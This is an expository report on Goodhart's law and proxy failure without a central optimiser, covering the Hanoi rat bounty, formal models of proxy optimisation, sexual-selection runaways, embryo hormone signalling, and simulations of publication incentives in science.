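# Goodhart's law in decentralised systems: proxy failure without a central optimiser

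## What proxy failure is, and what it means to have no central optimiser

Proxy failure occurs when a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal because rewards depend on the measure. The goal is an outcome people want, such as good schooling or a city with fewer rats. The proxy is an observable stand-in for the goal, used to decide whom to pay, hire, promote or imitate. Economists usually call the effect Goodhart's law, and social scientists call it Campbell's law. In their standard examples, an official or a manager set the target and could have set a different one. Many systems that run on measures have no such person. Scientists everywhere compete on publication counts, for example, but no single person imposed that competition or could end it.

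Hanoi's rat bounty of 1902 did have someone in charge. That spring French colonial officials, afraid of bubonic plague, offered rat catchers a reward for every dead rat. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells what followed, drawing on the work of the historian Michael Vann. Deliveries climbed exponentially over the next months, while the rats underground seemed as numerous as ever. The corpses became a nuisance, so the officials began paying for tails instead, and opened the scheme to the whole city at one cent a tail. Thousands of tails came in. Then people noticed live rats without tails, perhaps spared so that they could breed, and some residents farmed rats for the bounty. When the officials ended the programme, the breeders released their worthless rats, and the city's rat population surged.

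The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on auditing in British universities. The economist Charles Goodhart had made a narrower point in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote him as saying that a pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that some measure of money moves with inflation and start steering by it, only to find that banks and traders change their behaviour and the relation disappears. The psychologist Donald Campbell, writing in the same decade about evaluating social programmes, held that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the more people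 will corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably made the point before Goodhart. His version is also harsher because it includes damage to the process being measured, as when a school that teaches to the test ends up with worse teaching as well as a useless statistic.

### Four parts and two conditions

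John and colleagues argue that these laws and many related ones describe a single mechanism. An evaluator has a goal that it cannot observe well enough to act on, so it rewards or selects agents by a proxy, meaning some output or property of each agent that it can observe. The agents then produce more of the proxy, or those that happen to produce more of it multiply. John and colleagues call the evaluator a "regulator", but this report keeps that word for government bodies. In Hanoi the evaluator was the colonial government and the agents were the people bringing in rats. An agent need not be human, or even active, but it must have more than one way of producing the proxy. If hunting had been the only way to get a rat's tail, the bounty would have been much less likely to go wrong.

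John and colleagues think an evaluator can rarely reward its goal directly, for three reasons. First, many goals are not "legible", a term they take from the anthropologist James C. Scott, meaning that they are not visible in a form anyone could act on. Nobody could take a running census of Hanoi's rats, and even a perfect census would not have told the officials whom to pay, since it would not show who had caused a fall in the total. Second, a proxy that tracked a complex goal perfectly would have to predict every consequence of everything an agent might do, including things no agent has thought of yet. Third, an evaluator has to choose between options. If it ranks them consistently, so that preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C, it behaves as if it were giving each option a single number, however many considerations went into that number. This argument applies only where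 rankings are consistent, and John and colleagues grant that some social goals cannot be ranked in this way.

Using a proxy is therefore normal, and most proxies work up to a point. On their account, pressure towards failure arises when two conditions hold. The proxy must have consequences for the agents, with higher stakes creating greater pressure. The system must also be complex enough that some things raise the proxy without serving the goal, or serve the goal without raising the proxy. In Hanoi, officials paid for rat tails to encourage hunting, which produced tails and reduced the number of rats. But the payment also encouraged breeding, which produced tails and more rats. It gave nobody a reason to block up burrows, which would have reduced the number of rats without producing tails.

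Effort tends to drift towards whatever raises the proxy alone, because that often takes fewer resources than serving the goal as well. John and colleagues add that no one has to look for these shortcuts deliberately. Even if agents are passive and variation is random, the system will eventually arrive at the most efficient way of producing the proxy, whatever the effect on the goal. They also suppose that more complex systems contain more shortcuts. This is plausible, but they describe it as a hypothesis that has not been rigorously tested, and they admit that they do not know what a formal model of their unified mechanism would look like.

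Pressure on a proxy does not always make it fail. Some proxies have a causal tie to the goal that agents cannot fake. Others inflate, meaning that everyone's score rises without a matching rise in the goal, but the ranking of agents stays informative. If every student's grade goes up by the same amount, for example, the best student still comes top. An evaluator may also tolerate a lot of noise before a better measure is worth adopting. But a proxy can drift so far from the goal that the whole scheme collapses, as the bounty did.

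In their reply to commentators, John and colleagues distinguished open failure, in which a proxy is poor for reasons unrelated to anyone chasing it, from closed failure, in which it gets worse because agents chase it. Closed failure is the subject here. The two can call for opposite remedies. Wider use may help a hiring quota that does little because few employers apply it, but if teachers are drilling pupils for a test, putting more weight on the test will probably make matters worse. A low correlation between a proxy and a goal is therefore weak evidence of closed failure by itself. Better evidence would be a correlation that falls as the rewards rise, or at least agents observed raising the proxy without advancing the goal.

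### Markets and peahens as evaluators

John and colleagues argue that an evaluator can be a person or an institution, but also a market or a population of peahens choosing mates by their tails. Feedback can take the form of wages, survival, growth or offspring, and none of these requires anyone to be aware of a goal.

The apparent goal of a peahen that picks a showy male is healthy offspring. She behaves as if she were after them, and biologists find it efficient to describe her that way without supposing that she has any such aim in mind. This style of description is called teleonomy. It fits markets more loosely. John and colleagues list prosperity or wellbeing as the goal, profit or GDP as the proxy, companies as the agents and the market as the evaluator. But a market would go on selecting companies by profit even if nobody's wellbeing improved. The peahen's goal belongs to the animal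 that does the choosing, or at least to her lineage. In the economic case the market does the choosing, but the wellbeing is that of the people who buy, sell and work there, so somebody has to say whose wellbeing counts.

Pernu, one of the commentators, pressed on this point using drug addiction, which John and colleagues treat as proxy failure inside the brain. Dopamine signals normally stand in for the value of an action, and a drug raises the signal directly without adding value. This is a failure from the standpoint of the person's long-term aims, but Pernu answered that it is a success from the standpoint of the dopamine system. Pernu therefore argued that talk of goals and agents is misleading in a theory that claims to be fully general, and that if we must judge failure at all, we should judge it from the standpoint of the larger system that contains the others.

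John and colleagues accept the premise, but reply that proxy failure is always relative to a particular choice of evaluator, goal and agent, and that no goal is the "correct" one. They reject the proposal to defer to the larger system and give a good counterexample. A company that sells an addictive product may serve the larger system's measure, profit, very well through a proxy failure in its customers' brains. Most people would say that the customers' goals should count in this case, rather than the economy's throughput.

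In this reply, John and colleagues concede that one can always describe a system in terms of some goal for which nothing has failed. If so, one can presumably also find a goal for which almost anything has failed. A claim of proxy failure then means little unless we name the goal and its owner before looking at the evidence. Even the Hanoi case is open to dispute. Another commentator, Fernández-Dols, blamed the goal of recreating France in colonial Vietnam, not the counting of rats. John and colleagues agree that some goals deserve to be abandoned, but they think it goes too far to blame goals in general for proxy failure.

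### Three tests for a central optimiser

A central optimiser is a single decision-maker who chooses the proxy, sets the rewards and can change both. Most real systems fall between having one and having none, so it helps to ask who chose the proxy, who can change it and who bears the loss when it fails.

The colonial government in Hanoi fits all three. It chose to pay for rat corpses, was free to switch to tails and did, and was left with the rats, as were the residents. An old joke about Soviet planning, which John and colleagues repeat while calling it apocryphal, differs on the third. In the joke, the Central Committee rewarded a factory for the number of nails it made and got millions of flimsy ones. It then rewarded weight and got a single immense nail. The planners chose the proxy and could change it, but the loss fell mainly on people who needed nails. This difference matters because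 John and colleagues argue that divergence stays within bounds chiefly where some pressure acts on the evaluator too. An evaluator harmed by its own bad measures has a reason to find better ones, and it disappears if it doesn't.

The answers can also depend on which level of the system one looks at. A sales manager who pays staff by the number of telephone calls may find them cutting calls short to fit more in. She chose that proxy, can drop it, and loses revenue if she keeps it, so within her department she is a central optimiser. But her company competes for customers and capital on terms that no one in the company can change, and at that level she is one agent among thousands.

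A decentralised system is one with many evaluators, none of whom can change the proxy for the rest. Each may be free to stop using it, but doing so alone can put them at a disadvantage. If a university marks its students severely while others go on inflating grades, its graduates look worse on paper than equally able graduates from elsewhere. This loss, which falls on whoever abandons a poor proxy while everyone else keeps using it, is called first-mover disadvantage. John and colleagues give the example of Princeton University, which tried to halt grade inflation by itself. No other university followed, Princeton's standing among students fell, and it eventually gave the policy up. Every university could prefer a stricter scale and still inflate grades because it would lose by changing first, so the survival of inflated grades does not show that universities are content with them.

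### How the measure and the goal come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four kinds. In the regressional kind, selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its error, so the top scorers are on average worse than their scores indicate. In the extremal kind, selection pushes the measure far outside the range in which its relation to the goal was observed, and the relation no longer holds. In the causal kind, the evaluator intervenes to raise the measure and breaks the causal link that made it informative. In the adversarial kind, agents with their own goals respond to the evaluator's choice of measure in ways that make it a worse guide to the evaluator's goal.

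Regressional failure is the mildest of the four kinds and the only one that is unavoidable. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G the goal. Suppose, for example, that the goal and the noise are independent and follow the same bell curve centred on zero. An agent who scores 2 then has an expected goal value of only 1, because noise accounts, on average, for half of the score. The evaluator should still prefer that agent to one who scores 0, but should expect the agent's goal value to be lower than the score. As an example of extremal failure, Manheim and Garrabrant give instruments that read too low in winds stronger than they were built for, so that the relation between measured wind and damage changes just where the damage is greatest.

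Selection alone can produce both of these effects, without anyone intervening in the system, and Manheim and Garrabrant count evolutionary selection as one form of selection. Both effects therefore carry over more or less unchanged to systems without a central optimiser. Causal failure can also occur in such systems. It seems to require someone to act on the system, but many people acting separately are enough. Manheim, in a separate 2018 paper on systems with several agents, calls this accidental steering. Several parties each alter a system, at least one of them fails to anticipate what the others will do, and together they cause a failure that a single party could have caused alone, though they need not intend it.

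### The baseline: a single optimiser

The mathematical work on how bad proxy failure can get covers the case where one decision-maker pursues one fixed proxy. The usual model comes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who published it in 2020 to study AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want. Neth explains and criticises the model in *Against Proxy Optimization*.

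A state of the world is a list of n numbers, each the amount of some feature that matters. True value depends on all n features, but the proxy omits some because they are hard to measure. More of any feature is better, but resources are limited, so beyond a certain point more of one means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum level. If somebody maximises the proxy, every feature it omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted feature were above its minimum, one could still raise the proxy score by lowering that feature and spending the resources saved on a feature the proxy includes.

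Neth's example has two features, x for happiness and y for beauty, with true value x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. The best feasible state has both at about 3.32, for a total of about 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure and the optimiser maximises x alone. It drives y down to 0, which leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the total are both about 4.25. Whether this counts as a disaster depends on the starting point. The optimiser has made things a good deal worse if it started from (3, 3), with a total of 6, but slightly better if it started from (2, 2), with a total of 4.

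Neth's criticism centres on that dependence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rest their warning on a technical condition, compactness, which guarantees that true value will eventually fall below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can sink low enough. Neth objects that the warning depends too heavily on this proviso. In the example the condition holds, yet someone who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off, because y cannot go below zero. He also objects that compactness excludes any scale of value with a lower limit, although proxies can surely fail when there is a limit to how bad things get.

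He replaces it with a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some feature that the proxy omits is currently above its floor, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. If the condition holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave things worse than they were. It holds at (3, 3) and fails at (2, 2), as it should. It is also a fairly modest assumption about a real institution. A philosophy department whose papers have some originality would presumably be worse off if none of them had any, however many it published. The results for both versions of the model concern where the process ends up. Neth notes that they do not show how fast it gets there or account for strategic behaviour among several parties.

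The remedy he finds most plausible is to monitor the true goal, stop pursuing the proxy once the goal begins to fall, and then look for a better proxy. He assumes that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse even when they cannot say by how much. This is sensible advice for a government whose target is not working as intended, but it requires someone with the power to stop the process, and a decentralised system has no such person.

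### Selection with no optimiser at all

In an illustration with invented numbers, a population contains two types of agent. Honest agents score 1 on the measure and contribute 1 to the goal. Measure-only agents put all their effort into the measure, so they score 1.2 and contribute nothing to the goal. No agent changes type, plans or sets a target. Each type grows in proportion to its score, as firms might grow with their profits or laboratories with their grants. Measure-only agents begin as 1% of the population.

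Their numbers relative to the honest agents grow by a factor of 1.2 each round, which gives the following course.

| Round | Share of measure-only agents | Average measure | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 6% | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| 25 | 49% | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 99% | 1.20 | 0.01 |

The measure improves steadily. The goal falls by only about 5% in the first ten rounds, so even someone watching it would notice little wrong. Most of the damage comes in the next thirty rounds. The arithmetic is the same if imitation replaces growth, so that agents copy whoever scores well.

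Policing can stop measure-only agents from spreading. If inspectors catch a fraction c of them in each round, and those caught score nothing, their average score is 1.2(1 − c). They gain ground only while this exceeds the honest agents' score of 1, so catching more than about 17% of them halts the spread. Catching fewer only slows it. At 10%, they still reach half the population, but after about 60 rounds instead of 25. If the inspectors also wrongly punish 5% of the honest agents, they must catch about 21% of the measure-only agents to stop the spread. These thresholds are low because they rest on the assumption that cheating scores only 20% more. If it scored double, the inspectors would have to catch half. Catching cheats also requires someone to look past the measure, which takes effort, and each evaluator would rather another one did it.

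A formula from evolutionary theory, due to the population geneticist George Price, puts the general case compactly. Write m for an agent's score on the measure and g for its contribution to the goal. If agents grow in proportion to m, then over one round of selection

change in average g = Cov(m, g) / average m

where Cov(m, g), the covariance, is positive if agents with higher scores also tend to contribute more to the goal, and negative if they tend to contribute less. This is only the selection term. The full equation has another, for changes within the agents themselves, such as honest ones learning to cheat. In the population above the covariance is negative from the start, and it is largest in size when the two types are equally common. At that point it equals −0.05, the average score is 1.1, and the average goal drops by about 0.045 in a single round.

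Selection on a proxy helps whenever the covariance is positive, and the covariance depends on which agents are present. In a population that is half honest and half idle, where idle agents score 0.5 and contribute nothing, the covariance is +0.125, and one round of selection raises the average goal from 0.50 to 0.67. The result changes if the population starts with 50% honest, 49% idle and 1% measure-only agents. The idle agents quickly disappear, and after six rounds the honest agents make up 93% of the population. Their share then falls, and by round 22 it is below the initial 50%, even though the average score has risen in every round.

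## Animal signals: peacock tails and embryo hormones

Peahens choose their mates mainly by the male's tail. Nobody designed this measure, and no hen can change what the others prefer. Peacocks do not game it on purpose either, since males with longer tails inherited them.

### Fisher's runaway

Early in the twentieth century, the geneticist Ronald Fisher explained how a preference could push a signal far beyond any use it once had. Suppose that longer-tailed males are at first slightly healthier, and that some hens inherit a preference for long tails. Their chicks do a little better than average, so the preference spreads. The chicks also tend to inherit genes for the preference from their mother and genes for long tails from their father. Both sexes carry both sets of genes, though only sons grow the tail and only daughters act on the preference. A hen who picks a long-tailed male is therefore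 likely to pick one that also carries genes for the preference. The preference becomes more common, long-tailed males win more matings, and tails grow longer still, even if tail length is no longer linked to health.

Once other hens prefer long tails, a hen who ignores tail length can also expect fewer grandchildren. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a short-tailed son has an 80% chance of surviving to breed and a long-tailed son only 50%, but that long-tailed survivors average two matings and short-tailed survivors one. A long-tailed son can then expect 1.0 matings and a short-tailed son 0.8, so a hen who picks the hardier, short-tailed male has sons who mate less. If all the hens lost the preference at once, and survivors of both kinds mated equally often, short-tailed sons would mate more, by 8 to 5. But a hen who lost it alone would have fewer grandchildren, and this first-mover disadvantage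 can preserve a signal that has stopped indicating quality.

Russell Lande published the first formal model of the process in 1981, and *Runaway evolution from male-male competition* restates its two main results. Write z for the average tail length, θ for the length best for survival, y for the strength of the hens' average preference, b for the strength of sexual selection and c for the strength of natural selection against tails that depart from θ. Tails stop changing when

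z = θ + (b/c) y

At that point the matings gained from a little more tail exactly offset the survival lost. A whole line of combinations satisfies the equation, so the model does not single out one tail length as correct. The population runs away from the line if

(G_mf / G_mm) b > c

where G_mm is the genetic variance in tail length and G_mf is the genetic covariance between tail and preference. Their ratio is the distance the preference moves when selection moves the tail by one unit. Each added unit of tail increases the pull of natural selection by c, but it also brings a stronger preference, which increases the pull of mate choice by b times the ratio. If the second increase is larger, every step makes the next one bigger. With b at 0.2 and c at 0.05, for example, the ratio must exceed 0.25.

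Runaway is therefore possible but far from automatic. In the simulations for *Evolution of female multiple mating*, preference and display rose together until they hit the program's upper limit, but neither carried any disadvantage, which cannot be true of a peacock's tail. *The evolution of phenotypes and genetic parameters under preferential mating* derived the genetic quantities from simulated matings, and under one mate-choice rule, no run met Lande's condition. Ornaments may also evolve without runaway. Selection does not push a population along the line in either direction, so chance can move it, and *Darwin Versus Wallace* quotes the view that this drift alone can produce substantial elaboration.

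### Embryos that make their mothers' hormone

It is hard to reconstruct how the peacock's tail evolved. McCoy and Haig (2020), in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice*, examined early human pregnancy, where the signals are hormones and biologists know the genes behind them. A mother who loses a poor embryo early can invest in a better one later, and her body does this without her deciding to. They cite estimates that at least 22% of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70%, die in the first month after conception. The goal is offspring worth the investment, the agents are embryos, and each mother's body is an evaluator.

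The uterus keeps its lining only while it receives progesterone. For the first weeks, the progesterone comes from the corpus luteum, a gland that forms from the ruptured follicle after ovulation. The corpus luteum needs luteinizing hormone (LH) from the mother's pituitary gland, and the amount it needs rises quickly. About two weeks after ovulation, the LH supply falls short, and menstruation removes the lining along with any embryo in it. By the seventh week, the placenta makes enough progesterone to replace the corpus luteum.

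Embryos of monkeys, apes and humans survive this deadline by releasing chorionic gonadotropin (CG), a close relative of LH, into the mother's blood. McCoy and Haig conjecture that this began as cheating, because an embryo that supplied the hormone itself could keep the corpus luteum going and bypass any screening the mother's body had previously done. But CG is a protein with sugars attached, and only an embryo in working order can make much of it. Mothers could therefore test embryos by requiring more hormone. In support, they point out that the steep rise in the LH requirement does not occur in mammals whose embryos make no CG.

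Embryos then evolved ways to pass without being any healthier. Humans carry six copies of the gene for the distinctive part of CG, and rhesus macaques carry three. Human CG also lasts much longer than LH because it has an extra stretch of protein at one end. Estimates of its half-life run from 11 to 462 hours, compared with about 21 to 25 minutes for LH. At a constant rate of production, a hormone's concentration settles at a level proportional to its half-life, so even an 11-hour half-life gives an embryo roughly 26 times the concentration that LH would reach with the same output. Horses evolved their own CG independently, and it also lasts longer than their LH. Thirty minutes after injection, 75% of the CG was still in circulation but only 25% of the LH.

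### The proxy treadmill

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that sound embryos produce 10 units of hormone, weak ones produce 6, and the mother's body requires 8. A mutation that doubles output lets a weak embryo pass with 12. The mutation spreads until sound embryos produce 20 and weak ones 12, so every embryo passes the test. Mothers whose bodies require 16 now waste fewer resources on weak embryos, so the higher requirement spreads too. The test is then as informative as it was at the start, but passing it takes twice as much hormone, and another mutation can restart the cycle.

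McCoy and Haig call this cycle the proxy treadmill. John and colleagues describe three signs of it. Instability means no requirement stays adequate for long, because agents keep finding easier ways to meet it. Escalation means agents produce more of the same proxy and evaluators demand more of it. Elaboration means the signal changes in kind or acquires new parts, as CG did with its longer-lasting form. The treadmill needs only evaluators who want to tell good agents from poor ones, and poor agents who gain by hiding the difference. It does not depend on Fisher's genetic link between preference and trait.

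In mate choice, Fisher's lock-in makes signals still more elaborate. McCoy and Haig imagine hens that judge males by the redness of their feathers. If some males evolve feathers that look 25% redder, hens can raise their standard by 25% or start to demand a vigorous dance as well. A hen who stopped caring about redness would have drab sons, so the old preference survives as what McCoy and Haig call "aesthetic residue", and males end up needing both the red feathers and the dance.

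Long-tailed dance flies are a more direct example of a proxy that no longer tracks its goal. Males prefer females with swollen abdomens, which should indicate well-developed eggs. But females swallow air before they display, inflating pouches that completely hide how developed their eggs are. In a related species without pouches, abdomen size still tracks egg development.

### A selfish pair of genes

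*Selfish evolution of placental hormones* (Keegan and Patten, 2022) explains the same hormonal history without any test of embryo quality. The LH and CG genes sit side by side on human chromosome 19, so embryos usually inherit them together. If a version of this pair makes mothers produce less LH and embryos produce more CG, a mother with one copy of it tends to lose the embryos that do not inherit it, however healthy they are. Embryos that inherit it make up for the missing LH with their own CG.

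An ordinary mother passes each ordinary pair to half of her N surviving offspring. In a mother carrying one copy of the new version, let t be the share of embryos without it that die, and let s be the proportion by which her total number of surviving offspring falls. She then passes the new version to (1 − s)N/(2 − t) surviving offspring, which is more than N/2 whenever t > 2s. If every embryo without the new version dies, it spreads as long as these mothers lose less than half of their lifetime offspring. The actual loss could be much smaller, because a woman who miscarries early can soon conceive again.

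Both accounts predict that production of the hormone will shift from mothers to embryos, and both could be true at different stages. They differ over what benefits from the lost pregnancies. If mothers are screening embryos, at least some of the losses help the mother reproduce, whereas on Keegan and Patten's account they benefit only the genes that cause them. Many miscarried embryos have abnormal chromosomes, which supports screening, but such abnormalities are also common in embryos generally. McCoy and Haig also predict that the mother's hormone receptors have evolved rapidly to resist the embryo's signal. Evidence of that would support their account, because the receptor gene is on chromosome 2 and so cannot belong to the selfish pair.

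The gene copies and half-lives show that the hormone signal escalated and changed form, and that embryos evolved ways to raise it that are unrelated to their health, but not that mothers' bodies use CG to judge embryo quality or that CG is now a worse guide to it than it used to be.

### Looking redder without the pigment

In *Carotenoid scarcity, synthetic pteridine pigments and the evolution of sexual coloration*, Grether, Hudon and Endler (2001) call carotenoids, the pigments behind many red, orange and yellow displays, "the classic example of an honest signal of mate quality". Animals cannot make carotenoids and have to eat them, so a bright male has presumably foraged well. But male guppies also colour their orange spots with pteridines, red pigments they make themselves. John and colleagues treat this as a way of gaming the measure.

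The guppies are a weaker example than they seem. *Countergradient Variation in the Sexual Coloration of Guppies* (Grether, Cummings and Hudon, 2005) compared streams in Trinidad with different carotenoid availability. In the males' spots, the amount of pigment they make themselves rose and fell with the amount of carotenoid, so the ratio of the two stayed roughly constant. If males were using their own pigment to disguise a poor diet, they should have more of it where carotenoids are scarce. The preprint *Pteridine pigments compensate for environmental availability of carotenoids* reports that pattern in agamid lizards, but it found no correlation between their pigment levels and indices of sexual selection. The lizards may simply be using whichever pigment is easier to obtain.

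The bird evidence comes from *Ramphocelus* tanagers, whose males are vivid and females mostly dull. *Microstructures amplify carotenoid plumage signals in tanagers* (McCoy, Shultz and colleagues, 2021) examined one museum specimen of each sex from ten kinds of tanager. Males had much more saturated colours, yet the two sexes had similar carotenoids, with an estimated female-to-male ratio of 0.95. The males' feathers had wider, more oblong barbs, the branches that carry the pigment. In an optical simulation at one red wavelength, about 74% more light power passed through the centre of a typical male barb than through that of a female one, which should give a richer colour from the same pigment.

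This undermines the idea that a male's colour simply reflects how much pigment he could obtain. Females carry similar pigments without displaying them, which would be odd if carotenoids were mainly a signal that is hard to produce. But the sample was small, the pigment method measured signal strength instead of absolute amounts, and darker melanin in the females accounted for part of the difference. McCoy and colleagues also did not measure the males' health. If every male in a species has the same wide barbs, they all look redder, but the male with the most pigment may still look reddest.

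### When signals stay honest

Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that extravagant signals can be reliable because they are wasteful. His handicap principle holds that a strong male can bear a burden that would ruin a weak one. Suppose a bigger tail brings matings worth 10 units of reproductive success, but growing it takes 6 units from a strong male and 14 from a weak one. Only the strong male gains by growing it, so hens can use the tail to identify strong males. If it took 6 units from both, both would grow it and hens would learn nothing. The wastefulness of a signal is therefore no evidence of honesty unless weaker males lose more by producing it. The principle has been very influential in biology and economics, although John and colleagues note that some critics call it an "erroneous hypothesis".

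Some signals, which biologists call index signals, may be reliable without being wasteful because a physical process ties them to the quality they indicate. McCoy and Haig suggest that a courtship display combining song, drumming and whole-body movement is harder to fake than a single trait. Selection also acts on the choosers, because a female who is easily fooled leaves fewer healthy descendants.

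Honest signalling explains a signal better when faking it is physically impossible or harms weak animals more than strong ones, and when choosers can change their standards before an easy imitation spreads. The treadmill takes over when an easy imitation appears, and Fisher's process takes over when a son's attractiveness to mates adds more to his mother's number of descendants than his health does. A single signal can pass from one regime to another. McCoy and Haig describe a sea lamprey pheromone that began as a cue given off by larvae. Males copied the cue to attract females. It then became informative about a male's size and condition, and males evolved up to an 8,000-fold increase in production. Biologists might call the signal honest or deceptive depending on which stage of its evolution they studied.

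### Whether evolution can fail

A signal can only fail relative to a purpose, and evolution has none. A runaway tail is a bad guide for the peahen if her goal is healthy chicks, but a very good one if her goal is as many grandchildren as possible, because attractive sons produce grandchildren wherever other hens like long tails. Selection favours something closer to the second goal, so runaway on its own is a doubtful case of proxy failure. Tails can still stop predicting health, however, and John and colleagues cite the ornithologist Richard Prum's suggestion that outrageous ornaments may make some birds more likely to go extinct.

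The embryo case withstands the objection better. A mother's reproductive interests differ from those of any one embryo, and biologists can express both as numbers of descendants. A weak embryo that survives because of extra gene copies may prevent its mother from having a healthier child later, which is a loss to her even in evolutionary terms.

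## Science: publication and citation counts

Societies fund scientific research to get reliable and useful knowledge. Judging whether a paper provides it takes time and expertise, and a committee with hundreds of applicants for one post has little time. Counting each applicant's papers and citations is much quicker. Committees also look at the h-index, the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, and at journals' impact factors, which reflect how often papers cite a journal's recent articles. The agents here are researchers and their laboratories, and the evaluators are universities, funding agencies, journals and the organisations that compile rankings.

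No one runs this system, and each evaluator counts publications and citations partly because the others do. A university that stopped counting them would still need its staff to win grants from funders who look at publication records, and it would still appear in rankings based on citations. If a journal editor ignored citations, the journal's impact factor might fall. Authors would then send their best work elsewhere, because their employers look at impact factors.

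In *Proxy failure in academia*, Watve (2024) describes how authors, journals and institutions reinforce one another's failures. Citations raise a journal's prestige, and publishing in prestigious journals improves a researcher's CV, so editors and authors both gain from inflating citations. Reviewers sometimes press authors to cite the reviewers' own papers, and authors may agree in order to get published. Institutions that rely on these measures avoid the work of reading the papers. Watve contrasts this with business, where a company's owners can monitor profit directly and correct bad measures used at lower levels. The people at the top of science have no independent view of progress, so they may mistake a growing number of papers for it. His main example, that type 2 diabetes research has achieved little despite its volume, is open to dispute, but the mechanism does not depend on it.

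### Honest laboratories under selection

In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) asked whether rewarding publication could make research worse even if no scientist cheated. They simulated 100 laboratories, each described mainly by its power, its effort and how often it repeats published studies.

Power, W, is the chance that a lab gets a positive result when its hypothesis is true. It covers the whole process of research, including how the lab chooses its analyses, so a lab can have high power in this sense with a small sample. Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for rigour. The false-positive rate, α, is the chance of a positive result when the hypothesis is false, and it depends on both:

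α = W / (1 + (1 − W)e)

Declaring every hypothesis true gives a lab a power of 1, but also a false-positive rate of 1. More effort brings α down, but rigorous work is slow. In each time step, a lab starts a study with probability

h = 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ e

In the model, one new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. Labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows what the formulas imply if power stays at 0.8 and labs study only new hypotheses.

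| Effort | False-positive rate | True findings published per 100 steps | False findings published per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 36% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 88% |

The least careful lab publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also publishes more true findings, because it completes more studies and the formulas do not make carelessness reduce statistical power. But readers cannot tell its 8 true findings from its 60 false ones. The model therefore shows a failure if the goal is a literature people can rely on, though someone who cared only about the total number of true findings in print might see none.

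After each step, the program draws ten labs at random and removes the oldest. It then draws another ten and adds a copy of the one that has earned the most from its publications, occasionally with small changes to its traits. The copying represents students who start their own labs and researchers who imitate successful colleagues. As with the measure-only agents in the earlier illustration of selection, careless methods can spread without anyone noticing that they bring more success.

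In the first runs, power could evolve while effort stayed fixed. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every lab confirmed every hypothesis it tested. Smaldino and McElreath call this unrealistic, since no lab could get away with it and institutions can check some aspects of power. They then held power constant and let effort evolve. Effort fell to a low level, and false discoveries rose.

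They also tested whether replication, meaning the repetition of published studies, could stop the decline under favourable conditions. Journals published all replications, each worth half as much to a lab as a new finding. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained from the finding. Replication started at 1% of studies and rose to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. Fixing the rate at 50% slowed the decline but did not stop it.

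To find out why, Smaldino and McElreath compared careful and careless labs, with false-positive rates of 5% and 20%, in a version of their model without evolution. With enough replication, the careful labs did better on average, but the highest scorers were careless labs that had escaped detection by luck. In the version with evolution, only the best of ten labs reproduces, so a few lucky careless labs can matter more than the average. The failure of replication therefore depends partly on how much of the reward goes to the top scorers. Smaldino and McElreath think academic careers work this way, because the most productive researchers have a disproportionate influence on funding and on who trains the next generation.

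### Five decades of low statistical power

Smaldino and McElreath also looked for signs of the process in published research. Statistical power is the chance that a test will detect an effect of a given size if it exists, a narrower idea than power in their model. Small samples reduce statistical power. The psychologist Jacob Cohen warned in 1962 that most psychology studies had far too little of it, and methodologists have repeated the warning since.

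Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. Average power was 0.24 for small effects, the most common size in social science, so tests would miss a real effect about three times in four. Power showed no upward trend, and the year of publication explained only about 0.1% of the variation. The true figure may be lower, because the reviews covered only published studies, which usually had enough power to find something.

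Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. If one hypothesis in ten is true and the false-positive rate is 5%, then 36% of positive results are false at a power of 0.8, and 65% at a power of 0.24. Yet small studies are cheap, and a lab that runs many of them can publish whichever ones give positive results.

The survey is good evidence that decades of advice achieved little, but it does not closely test the model. Statistical power seems closer to what the model calls effort, since larger samples take time and money. Effort in the model falls before it levels off, whereas the surveyed figures were flat throughout. Statistical power may already have reached its floor by 1960, but the survey has no earlier figures to confirm this.

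### When careful work pays

Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, took the same model and reached a more hopeful conclusion. They argued that a careful lab also chooses better hypotheses, because it reads the earlier literature and works out its theory before testing anything. In their version, the chance that a lab's hypothesis is true is

P(T) = (b₀ + b₁(e − 1)) / e

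where b₀ is the chance with minimum effort and b₁ the most that effort can achieve. With b₀ at 1% and b₁ at 25%, a lab with an effort of 1 picks a true hypothesis 1% of the time, and a lab with an effort of 10 does so about 23% of the time.

When all hypotheses had a 1% chance of being true, careless labs took over, as in the 2016 model. They also took over when the chance was 25%. But careful practice could survive when labs had to put in effort to find better hypotheses. A lab that slightly reduced its effort chose worse hypotheses but still tested them fairly well, so it had fewer positive results to publish.

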